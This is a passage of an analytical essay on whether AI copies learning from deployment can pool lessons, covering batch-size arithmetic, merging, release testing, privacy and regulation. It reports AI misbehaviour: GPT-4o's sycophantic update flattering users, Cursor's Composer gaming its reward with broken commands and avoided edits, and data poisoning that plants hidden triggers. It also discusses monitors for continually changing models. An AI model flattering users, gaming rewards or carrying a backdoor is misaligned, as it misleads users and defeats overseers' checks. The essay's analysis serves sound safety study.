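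Laboratories often take several training steps on each batch of answers, which can make efficiency start to fall at a smaller batch size. With eight steps per batch, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, calculated a critical batch of about 9,300 answers at a low learning rate and 1,900 at a rate ten times higher. They attribute this limit to the length of the steps. Training with larger batches takes fewer, longer steps, and where the error surface is curved, a long step in a good direction makes less progress than several short ones. Noise can't explain the limit, because each step used 60 to 2,000 times fewer answers than the noise scale they measured.

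Longer jobs may need more copies. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the upper limit on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt. The paper also compares GRPO with a method that trains a critic, a second model that reduces the noise by predicting how an attempt will turn out. On a simulated pendulum, GRPO needed 4 attempts per step to overtake the version that relied most on its critic when each attempt had 5 actions, 256 when each had 25, and about 65,000 when each had 200. A month of bookkeeping takes many more actions than an invoice that takes thirty. The comparison also suggests that a company could use fewer copies if it had a better training method.

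These figures are rough guides. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that in a different branch of reinforcement learning, the critical batch size was a poor predictor of which batch size worked best. The experiments on language models also used only one or a few kinds of task, while a deployment loop would cover hundreds of jobs. If 1,000 jobs had nothing in common and each had a critical batch of 10,000 episodes, the noise scale for all of them together would be about 10 million, because only a thousandth of each batch would be informative about a given job. A million copies could therefore be useful if they were spread over many jobs, even though nearly all of them would be wasted on a single job.

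### Repetition

Averaging reduces noise in this way only if the examples are independent, and copies of one model are not. They start from the same weights, so they tend to approach a job in the same way and make the same mistakes. Suppose the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Then N copies provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.001 between copies, a million copies are worth about 1,000 independent ones, and adding more could never raise the total above 1,000. A company could lower the correlation by giving copies different instructions or having them try different methods, but it would have to accept worse work from some of them.

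The work within a job also repeats. Suppose that 61 per cent of the cases in some job are of the most common kind, a quarter as many are of the second kind, a ninth as many are of the third, and so on. In n cases, the kind at rank r should turn up about 0.61n/r² times, so every kind up to rank √(0.61n) should turn up at least once. That is 78 kinds after 10,000 cases and about 780 after a million. The number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many copies meet only ten times as many kinds, and the average copy adds a tenth as many new ones.

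The kinds of case that no copy has yet seen are also rare. In this example, the chance that the next case is one of them falls from about one in 150 after 10,000 cases to one in 1,500 after a million. That improvement might not justify the effort of pooling for ordinary invoices, but it might be the main reason to pool for drug doses or rare invoice frauds.

The square root is an assumption, and real jobs will differ. If the shares fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/r^1.25, the number of kinds met would grow as n^0.8, so 100 times as many copies would meet about 40 times as many kinds. The diminishing returns that Patel expected in December 2025 fit the square-root pattern. He doubted that the millionth copy working as a consultant would see anything important that all the others had missed. One of his readers replied that many jobs have much longer tails, and argued that in AI research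 and physical work even the billionth copy would come across something important that the rest had not.

The reader's argument is strongest for jobs in which new kinds of cases keep appearing. Fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working, programmers build on libraries that did not exist a year ago, and a researcher who solves one problem moves on to another. Even then, the billionth copy has to work on something different to add much, because a billion copies that all run the same experiment learn little more than a few thousand would.

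The argument is much weaker for work that follows a fixed set of procedures. In his June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel cites bank tellers and travel agents as jobs that were predictable enough to automate long ago. He puts software engineering among the jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. Most jobs probably involve both kinds of work. A bookkeeper soon learns the account codes, for example, but may keep running into unfamiliar disputes with suppliers.

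What a copy learns can also be new without being useful elsewhere. Every building firm has its own suppliers and habits, so a copy at the millionth firm will learn facts that no other copy has learned. Those facts help that firm, but not a hospital or even most other builders.

### Order

Some lessons depend on earlier ones. A copy can't learn to judge whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is plausible until it can match deliveries to orders. Other lessons are slow because the feedback takes time to arrive, as with the supplier's statement that comes five weeks after the payment. Suppose a job consists of 100 lessons, and the feedback on each takes a week however many copies are practising. If 60 of the lessons are independent and the other 40 form a chain, one copy needs 100 weeks to learn them all in turn. Sixty-one copies need 40 weeks, and a million copies need just as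 long, because the lessons in the chain still have to be learned one after another.

Pooling makes the chain harder to shorten in one respect. When one lesson builds on another, the company has to pass on the result of the first before copies can usefully practise the second. Notes can pass it on within minutes, but a lesson that has to go into the weights must wait for the next update.

McCandlish and colleagues' formula has a similar limit. However large the batch, training needs S steps, one after another, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. S counts training steps rather than lessons, and a training program can run a hundred steps quickly if it already has the data. In reinforcement learning, though, the data should come from a recent version of the model, so the copies eventually have to go back to work with the new weights.

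With enough copies, one can sometimes get through several stages of a task by luck, without feedback along the way. Suppose a task has six stages, and an untrained copy has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each. One attempt in a million will succeed at all six, so a million copies, each making one attempt, should produce about one success for the training program to reinforce. Each additional stage would require ten times as many copies, whereas feedback after every stage would let a single copy complete the task with about ten attempts per stage.

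When a copy's own thinking is the slow step, running it faster helps more than adding copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power. In an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2018 work on batch size, wrote of millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy that thinks 50 times faster could work through a chain of programming exercises in a fiftieth of the time, but it would still have to wait five weeks for the supplier's statement.

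Epoch AI suggested in its October 2025 estimate that millions of digital workers who shared what they learned could pick up missing skills very quickly. That is plausible for skills made up of many separate pieces, such as the rules of 500 tax systems. It is less plausible for skills such as running a company, where each decision depends on the results of the last and a full cycle takes years.

### Setting volume against sample efficiency

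Even without noise, repetition and order, the volume of experience has to make up for low sample efficiency. If a model needs H times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, and N copies practise that skill and pool everything, then at best

speed of learning = N/H times one person's

Patel puts the gap at close to a million-fold. At that ratio, a million copies that pooled everything they learned would pick up a shared skill about as fast per hour as one person. Because they can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, they would learn it about four times as fast by the calendar.

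That is still useful to the company, because every current and future copy then has the skill. Patel makes this point about training in general, writing that nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on the code-hosting site GitHub before becoming a competent developer, but a company can spread the cost of training an AI that way over billions of sessions.

The broad intelligence explosion, however, requires learning many jobs at once, so the handicap matters more. To learn 500 jobs in parallel, each at one person's pace, a model with a million-fold handicap would need 500 million copies. That is close to the highest of Epoch AI's estimates, which assumes short contexts and the use of every Blackwell chip in the world. With a handicap of 10,000, the model would need five million copies, which is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone. With a handicap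 of 100, it would need 50,000.

The result therefore depends much more on H than on the number of copies, and H is very uncertain. Patel's figure of one million covers a model's whole basic training. For the next skill, H could be far smaller if the lesson fits into a note, but still very large if the skill takes thousands of scored attempts. Doubling the number of copies requires twice as many chips, whereas a better learning method could reduce H for every copy at once.

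### Whether one model has room for every job

Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion weights, a twentieth of the number of connections he thinks a human brain has. The merged model would need the skills of every occupation, while a person usually learns only one or two. This comparison may not mean much, since current models already store far more facts than any person, but there must be some limit to how much a model can hold.

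The model couldn't store a full record of the copies' work. A million copies that each produce 35 tokens a second would write about 3 trillion tokens a day, or 6 terabytes at two bytes per token. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so in less than two days the copies would write more text than it could hold. Training would have to keep the lessons and drop almost everything else.

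Lessons that apply throughout an occupation should fit easily in the model's weights. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, each with 10,000 lessons of 200 tokens. Together, the lessons would take up 4 gigabytes as text, or 0.04 per cent of the model's size. Weights may store text less efficiently than files do, and skills such as spotting odd invoices can't be measured in tokens, but there is a wide margin for both.

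If 100 million workplaces each had 10,000 local facts of 400 bytes, the text would come to 400 terabytes, or 40 times the size of a 10-terabyte model. These round numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the text would shrink when compressed because many workplaces share details. Even so, it would be wasteful for every copy to store the details of every workplace.

A company could build a larger model, but it could then run fewer copies. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, so adding weights need not add much arithmetic. But when a rack of chips serves hundreds of users at once, nearly all the weights are in use for someone. Epoch AI calculates that the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights from memory each time it produces the next token for its users, which often limits its speed.

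Keeping each firm's local details out of the shared weights would be more efficient. Copies could look them up in the firm's notes or load them as an adapter, which would also keep them from the firm's competitors.

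## Checking and serving the merged model

A merged model goes to every customer, so one bad merge could spoil the work of a million copies at once. Before release, the company has to check whether the model has lost skills, behaves differently or reveals private details, and whether anyone has slipped something harmful into the records. It then has to try the model with a few customers and keep the previous version ready in case it needs to switch back. All of this adds to the cycle time, which is the time between copies doing some work and copies running on weights that include the lessons from it.

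### Lost skills

To find skills that a merge has weakened or erased, the company can give the old and new versions the same test jobs and compare how often each one passes. The hard part is telling a real drop from bad luck. If the old version passes a share p of the time and the company wants to detect a drop of size d, a standard rule of thumb gives

attempts needed per version = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

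Detecting a fall in a job's success rate from 90 to 89 per cent takes 14,400 attempts. With that many, the company catches a real drop of that size about four times in five, and raises a false alarm for an unharmed job about one time in forty. Testing 1,000 jobs this way takes 14.4 million attempts, which would occupy 100,000 copies for a full day if each attempt takes ten minutes. Detecting a three-point fall takes only a ninth as many attempts, or less than three hours. Either way, about 25 unharmed jobs would appear worse by chance, and the company would have to test those again.

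Small losses can also build up. If every weekly merge lowered the score on the same skill by half a point, no single comparison of this size would reliably show the drop, but the score would be 25 points lower after 50 merges. The company therefore needs to compare each new version with both last week's version and one from several months ago.

### Changed behaviour

A model can pass all its job tests and still treat people differently. In the 2026 preprint *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues list several ways this could happen to a system that keeps learning. Its safety training may wear away, or a change in one habit may spread to another that seems unrelated. In one case they cite, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. In another, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it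 behave badly much more widely. These changes don't require a malicious user. They suggest that a medical system could learn from sympathetic conversations and become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing people's approval above all else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

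OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a better one. The company thinks that this signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Around the time it withdrew the update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

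OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Results from automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and neither they nor any other release test measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on their reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

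The A/B test, like the training, relied partly on users' ratings, so it was likely to favour the agreeable answers that the training had rewarded. A deployment loop would have the same problem, because customers' approval is the easiest signal to collect. If the clerk at the building firm approves whatever agrees with his own guess, a copy trained on his approvals will learn to agree with him, and an A/B test that counts approvals will show an improvement.

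The April update also resembled a merge, because OpenAI develops many small training changes, tests them separately and then combines them in one model. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing the bookkeeping and hospital specialists separately would likewise not show how the merged model behaves.

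OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics look good, and give more weight to experts' impressions. Automated tests can run overnight, but expert testing would probably take days because experts need time to talk to a model and compare notes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while a weekly loop would make about 50 a year.

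### Private details in shared weights

A model trained on text can memorise parts of it, especially details that are distinctive or appear many times. Suppose a hundred of the building firm's logs mention its discount from a timber supplier. A copy that later prepares a quote for a rival might fill in that discount without being asked. A rival could also ask for it directly. Filters can block some of these answers, but the detail stays in the weights. If the building firm leaves, the company can delete its logs, but to be sure of removing what the model learned from them, it has to go back to an earlier version and retrain it without them.

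One test is to plant invented secrets in the logs before training. If the secret is a nine-digit account number, the company can check where the merged model ranks it among the billion possible numbers. If the model has learned nothing about the number, the rank will be random. A model that ranks it in the top thousand has kept about 20 of the number's 30 bits. The test takes only hours, but covers only the kinds of secret the company thought to plant.

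Differential privacy gives a guarantee instead of a test. It requires the merged model to come out almost the same whether or not any one customer took part. For every possible outcome,

probability with the customer ≤ e^ε × probability without the customer + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including a customer's records can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ, such as one in a million. To achieve this, the training program limits the size of each customer's total weight change, adds up the changes and adds random noise to every weight.

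Suppose the limit is 1. A single merge with ε = 1 then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 5. This noise hides a lesson that only one firm has learned, which contributes at most 1, but hardly affects a lesson that 500 firms have learned, which can contribute up to 500. The method therefore protects the building firm's discount, but it also discards any useful lesson that only a few customers have learned, such as one from the first cases of a new fraud.

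More frequent merging requires more noise, because each merge reveals a little more about the same customer. To keep the same guarantee for the whole year, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of merges. Its standard deviation would have to be about 36 with 52 weekly merges and about 96 with 365 daily ones. A lesson would then have to come from at least a hundred customers to stand out. The noise also disturbs weights that no lesson needed to change, so it would probably do less damage in an adapter than in the main weights.

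### Harmful contributions

Some customers may try to teach the shared model something harmful, and they would not need to supply much of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of its kind. It found that 250 bad documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The paper also found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a deployment loop would do.

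The experiment used models far smaller than today's leading ones and mostly tested simple kinds of misbehaviour, but other research points the same way. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews studies which found that the effects of a small share of bad data lasted through later safety training, and that larger models were more vulnerable.

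Ordinary tests can miss the problem, because the model may behave normally except in particular circumstances. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a test for lost skills, and no fixed amount of testing would rule the problem out. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat, and they call for more research on defences.

A company could still make such contributions harder. It could limit how many records it takes from each customer, screen records before training, and accept a lesson only if several unconnected customers have supplied it. It should also record which customer supplied each example so that it can remove a bad source and retrain. Differential privacy would also help because it limits each customer's influence. Like the voting in Agent-Dice, these measures would discard some rare but correct lessons. But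 they add little to the cycle time, since the company can screen records while the copies are still working.

### Releasing to a few customers first

However good the tests are, some faults will appear only in real work. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 jobs, the company has to watch about 30,000 jobs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That is easy for a large company. If one per cent of a million copies switch to the new model and each handles 60 jobs a day, they will complete 600,000 jobs on the first day.

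But a fault can go unnoticed. The building firm learned about its double payment five weeks after the copy made it, so a trial of a few days would not catch a model that had started to pay duplicate invoices. The company could wait five weeks, or it could test the model on old cases whose results it already knows. Testing on old cases is much quicker, but they won't include a mistake that nobody has made before.

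The GPT-4o update shows how long a withdrawal can take even when users notice the problem quickly. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The company monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems, so the whole episode lasted five days.

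Restoring old weights is fairly simple if the company has kept them, but in a deployment loop the faulty model would also have affected the data for the next round of training. For several days its copies would have been producing logs in which customers approved flattering answers, and training on those logs could bring the fault back. The company would need to label every record with the model version that produced it, then discard or recheck the records from the faulty version. It would need to do the same with notes that the faulty copies wrote in shared stores.

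A day of automated tests, a few days of expert use and a trial of two or three days add up to about a week. A company could still merge every week by checking one version while its copies gathered lessons for the next, but the checks would delay each lesson from reaching customers by about a week. Daily releases would leave time for little more than the automated tests.

### Overseeing a model that keeps changing

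In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues that continual learning will undermine much of the current thinking on AI regulation. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it. If the model learns from millions of sessions every day, he argues, the checks made before its first release will soon be out of date. He also thinks laboratories will have to change how they do alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, because nearly all current methods aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. Patel knows of little research on guaranteeing that a model whose weights keep changing won't turn deceptive, or on preventing users from teaching it bad inclinations.

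He concludes that locking in safety rules now would be unwise. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single test before release.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, accepts much of the diagnosis in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). He points out that some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need the strictest rules. That measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. Audits also go out of date, and it gets harder to decide who is liable. In his example, a laboratory trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and everyday use by an insurance agent, who probably understands the model least of the three, gradually makes it discriminate again.

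Yet Wilf-Townsend draws the opposite conclusion from Patel. He thinks lawmakers should plan for continual learning when they judge proposals today, because recent experience shows that it is unsafe to assume a technology will never get good enough to matter. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, or for rules on how developers let their models change, but warns that monitoring individual users' versions could threaten those users' privacy.

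Patel's post contains two further reasons not to wait. First, a government could adopt a rule requiring regular inspections now, because they would work for fixed models too. Second, companies would have a stronger commercial reason to cut their checks short once models learn mainly from deployment. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. He argues that, with models that learn this way, such a delay would give up four months of experience to competitors.

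In the loop described here, copies receive new weights only when the company sends them, so the company can still test each version before release. Testing is harder if every user's copy learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a system should ideally be tested after every update, but that this is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ from user to user. A company with a million separately learning copies would have a million models to check, whereas merging leaves it with one main model, plus any notes and adapters that individual customers keep.

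For systems that change too often to test after every change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how the systems change over time. Evaluators would run a system through long periods of simulated use, pausing its learning at intervals to test it. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change. If the forecasts became unreliable, a circuit breaker would stop the learning or undo it. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may not work, because small differences in a system's experience might lead to large differences in its behavior, and harmless simulated runs can't prove that a system will never become harmful.

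Quarterly inspections could also miss faulty versions. A company that merged every week would release about 13 versions between visits, and GPT-4o's fault lasted five days. An inspector would have to check the company's release tests and its records of past versions, as well as the model running on the day.

The EU's AI Act already covers some of this. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work in certain medical devices. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the policy research centre CERRE, a provider must assess such a system for compliance, and a "substantial modification" after release legally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.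 Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if they "have been pre-determined by the provider" and assessed in advance.

A company could therefore merge every week without a new assessment, but only if it had set limits on what merges might change and stayed within them. A hiring tool that retrains each month on recent applications might qualify, but probably not if it also began to judge candidates' videos. CERRE considers it unsettled whether a supplier makes a substantial modification when it replaces the general-purpose model inside a high-risk product with a newer one. A deployment loop would do this to thousands of products every week. Updating one system can also disrupt others that depend on it. In CERRE's hospital example, a program that scores patients' risk before surgery becomes more accurate for elderly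 patients, but a warning system on the ward still has its alarms set for the old scores.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026. According to CERRE, the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027 or 2028 under an amendment that the EU has since adopted. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July 2026.

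General-purpose models come under separate rules. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that changes by the original developer never create a new model. A laboratory could therefore merge lessons into its model for years and it would legally be the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training computation, which an adapter for one building firm would never approach. For models that pose systemic risk, CADE Project's *European commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists duties that last throughout the model's life, including continuous risk assessment, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity. So a legislature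 can write rules for changing models before the technology arrives, though the EU's rules have not yet been applied to a model that changes every week.

### Serving one model or many

Once a version passes its checks, the cost of serving it to customers depends heavily on how many of them use the same weights. Companies save money by batching, which means producing the next token for many users at once. The chips do more arithmetic as the number of users grows, but they read the weights from memory only once for the whole batch.

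Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to design chips at Google, worked out how large a batch should be in an April 2026 interview with Patel, *Reiner Pope*. He compares it to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds with whoever is ready to board. The cheapest batch is roughly the one for which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. On most AI chips this gives

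best batch size ≈ 300 × (all the weights ÷ the weights used for one token)

Pope takes the ratio in brackets to be about 8 for DeepSeek's model, which, like Kimi K2.6, uses only some of its weights for each token. The best batch is then about 2,400 users. The figures he quotes for DeepSeek V3, 37 billion weights in use out of 700 billion, would give a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700, so the estimate is rough.

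Below the best batch size, the cost per token rises in proportion as the batch shrinks, because fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. If the best batch is 2,400, a firm running 240 copies at once on its own weights would pay about ten times as much per token as it would on shared weights. A firm with 24 copies would pay about 100 times as much, and a firm with one copy could in theory pay 2,400 times as much. Pope puts the worst case at about a thousand times, while Patel estimates a penalty of 100 times or more for one user on private weights. The lower figures are probably more realistic, because some costs per user, such as reading the user's own context, don't depend on batch size.

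These costs give small customers a strong reason to use one merged model. The building firm could not afford its own full set of weights, however well they suited it, but on the merged model it shares every batch with thousands of others. The company can also release a new version gradually, since one per cent of a million copies is 10,000, enough to fill a batch.

The penalty is much smaller if a private lesson fits in an adapter. Users can then share the main weights, and the chips read only a small extra part for each user. The adapter in the earlier example has 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the weights it modifies. By the same arithmetic, an adapter of that size would raise the cost of a token at most about sixfold. Smaller adapters would cost less, and notes need no separate weights. Patel makes the same exception, so his estimate applies only if a firm's lessons need full weight updates.

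Large organisations face much weaker pressure to merge. A bank with several thousand copies running at once could fill its own batches and keep a private version of the model at little extra cost, apart from paying for its own release checks. Such a bank also has some of the most useful experience to pool, and it would then lose very little by keeping its data to itself.

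## Systems that already learn from their users, and how to test for pooling

Social media companies and online shops already update shared model weights with what they learn from millions of users, often every day and sometimes every minute. Transformer describes social media algorithms as a sort of existing example of AI that learns continuously. These models have one narrow job, predicting what a person will watch, click or buy, and the person's next action usually shows whether the prediction was right.

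### Recommendation models

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its model combines tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user, video or product, with a neural network that turns those lists into a prediction. When someone likes a video, the system matches the like to its record of what it showed that person, and a training program adjusts both the tables and the network. The live service receives the changed table entries about once a minute and the network's weights once a day, when traffic is low.

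The model takes up several terabytes, but few entries change in any given minute. If 100,000 entries change and each holds 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes. All users share the same entry for a given video, so what the model learns from the first few thousand viewers can affect what everyone else sees minutes later. Some feedback is slower. A person may buy a product days after seeing it, so the system keeps the old record on disk until the purchase arrives.

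Liu and colleagues tested how much the update interval matters, using seven days of public data on advert clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and let it keep learning during the last two. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random advert that someone clicked above a random one that nobody clicked. A model that stopped learning after day five scored about 79.4 per cent, compared with 79.66 with updates every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from half-hourly updates, and going from hourly to half-hourly added almost nothing.

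In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same kind of score by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not report how old the batch-trained model was, so it is hard to tell how much of this larger gain came from updating often.

They say they update the model frequently mainly because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping up with these shifts. The system also deletes the entries of inactive users and old videos. A model that has learned this week's popular videos may recommend no better this week than last week's model did last week. Gains of this sort don't build on one another in the way the broad intelligence explosion would require.

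More recent systems use larger networks. *OneRec-Think* (2025) describes a recommender for short videos at the Chinese company Kuaishou, built on an open language model with eight billion weights. Every day, 80 GPUs train it on about 20 billion tokens of new user activity. *TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day and also trains continually on their responses.

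*Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports that a ranking model at the online marketplace Shopee had been learning continually for over six months when engineers tested a replacement. The replacement raised sales per user by 1.75 per cent in a two-week trial. Both models learned from the same daily stream, so the trial measured the effect of the new design, not of updating. But the case shows that a model can learn from new data for half a year and still be good enough to run a large marketplace's search page.

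### Robots and coding models

Robots gather experience more slowly, because each attempt happens in real time on physical equipment. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model that learns from people's demonstrations, from their corrections while a robot works, and from the robot's own attempts. The company reported that this roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks it tried. The tasks included making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. The robots start from one general model, which the company specialises for each task. The results therefore show that robots can learn from their own work, but not that practice on one task helps with another.

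Cursor trains two coding models on live sessions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company rewards Tab, its autocomplete model. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), a company post, reports that Composer, which edits code as an agent, gets a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties.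 Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, and Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts broken commands as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less.

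| System | Update interval | Feedback | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's advertising model | About a minute for tables, a day for the network | Users' actions, such as clicks | Ranking score 14 to 18 per cent better than with batch training |
| Kuaishou's video recommender | A day | Viewing and other user activity | No separate figure for updating |
| Shopee's search ranking | A day | Clicks and purchases | No separate figure for updating |
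| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, 21 per cent fewer suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | Users' responses to its work | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied replies down 3.13 per cent |

These systems show that one set of weights can learn from the feedback of a very large number of people and benefit all of them within hours. But the conditions are favourable, because each model has a narrow goal and gets most of its feedback quickly, within an hour in Composer's case. Each company also has the records in one place, so it can train a single model on everything. This is the simplest way to merge lessons, and it provides no evidence about whether copies trained separately on different customers' computers can be combined.

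These systems also don't show whether lessons carry over between very different jobs. Composer comes closest to the deployment loop, because it acts as an agent for people who judge its work. But most of its sessions are fairly short, and Jackson and colleagues report gains only in coding. Their plans include tailoring versions of Composer to particular organisations or types of work, which would bring it closer to the specialists Sutskever expects. The researchers also expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

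### A test for pooling

A test for general models has to separate what the copies learned from what the model could already do. Suppose job A is handling invoices for invented firms, whose rules can't have appeared in any training data. Some rules belong to one firm, such as an odd account code for timber. Others apply at every firm, such as requiring a second signature on credit notes above a certain sum. Job B is checking expense claims, where the forms and codes differ but some of the general rules still apply. A fixed set of tests in subjects such as programming and medical writing measures the old skills.

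The experimenters start 100 copies from the same weights and give each one 100 invoices, with the same kind of feedback. They merge what the copies learned and start a fresh copy on the merged weights, with no notes and an empty context. That copy then handles invoices from firms none of the others worked for, followed by expense claims and the tests of old skills.

The same 10,000 invoices should also produce two rivals to the merged model.

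| Version | Weights | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Original | None |
| Notes alone | Original | Everything the copies wrote down |
| Ordinary retraining | One model trained on all the copies' records together | None |
| Merged | Combined from copies that trained separately | None |

If the version with notes does as well as the merged one, the company has little reason to change the weights. If ordinary retraining does much better than merging, the merging method is losing lessons, and the company would do better to collect the records in one place, if customers allow it. If the merged model improves on invoices but not on expense claims, it has learned the invoice rules without getting better at checking accounts in general. If it does worse on the old skills, it has forgotten some of what it knew.

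Scores on different jobs aren't directly comparable, because some leave more room for improvement. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by dividing the improvement by the most that was possible:

gain = (score after learning − score without learning) / (best possible score − score without learning)

If the untrained copy gets 60 per cent of invoices right and the merged one gets 75 per cent, the gain is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent.

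The experimenters then repeat the test with 1, 10, 1,000 and 10,000 copies, each still handling 100 invoices, and plot the gain against the number of copies. For pooling to matter at the scale Patel imagines, the gain would have to keep rising into the thousands of copies. If it levels off at 100 copies, additional copies are mostly learning the same lessons. If the gain from merging falls while the gain from ordinary retraining keeps rising, the separate changes are interfering with one another.

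This plot mixes the effect of more copies with the effect of more invoices, because adding copies also adds invoices. A second series should keep the total at 10,000 invoices and divide them among 1, 10 or 100 copies. Any drop in the gain as the number of copies rises would then result from splitting up the learning.

A large company could afford this test. Training three versions at each of five numbers of copies gives 15 models, and the untrained model makes 16. By the rule of thumb for release checks, detecting a three-point difference near a 75 per cent success rate takes about 3,300 attempts per model on each job, or about 107,000 attempts across both jobs. If each attempt takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies would need about 18 hours. The learning stage takes longer and should run several times, because one good result could be luck.

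Success on invoices would be much less than the deployment loop needs. In a harder version, half the copies would handle invoices while the other half drafted hospital handover notes, and the merged model would have to keep both gains. Adding more unrelated jobs would show how many the weights can hold before the gains shrink. To test for acceleration, the experimenters could have the merged model learn a new job and count the examples it needs to reach a set score. If it needs fewer than the original model, and fewer again after each round, learning is speeding up.

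### What two 2026 benchmarks measure

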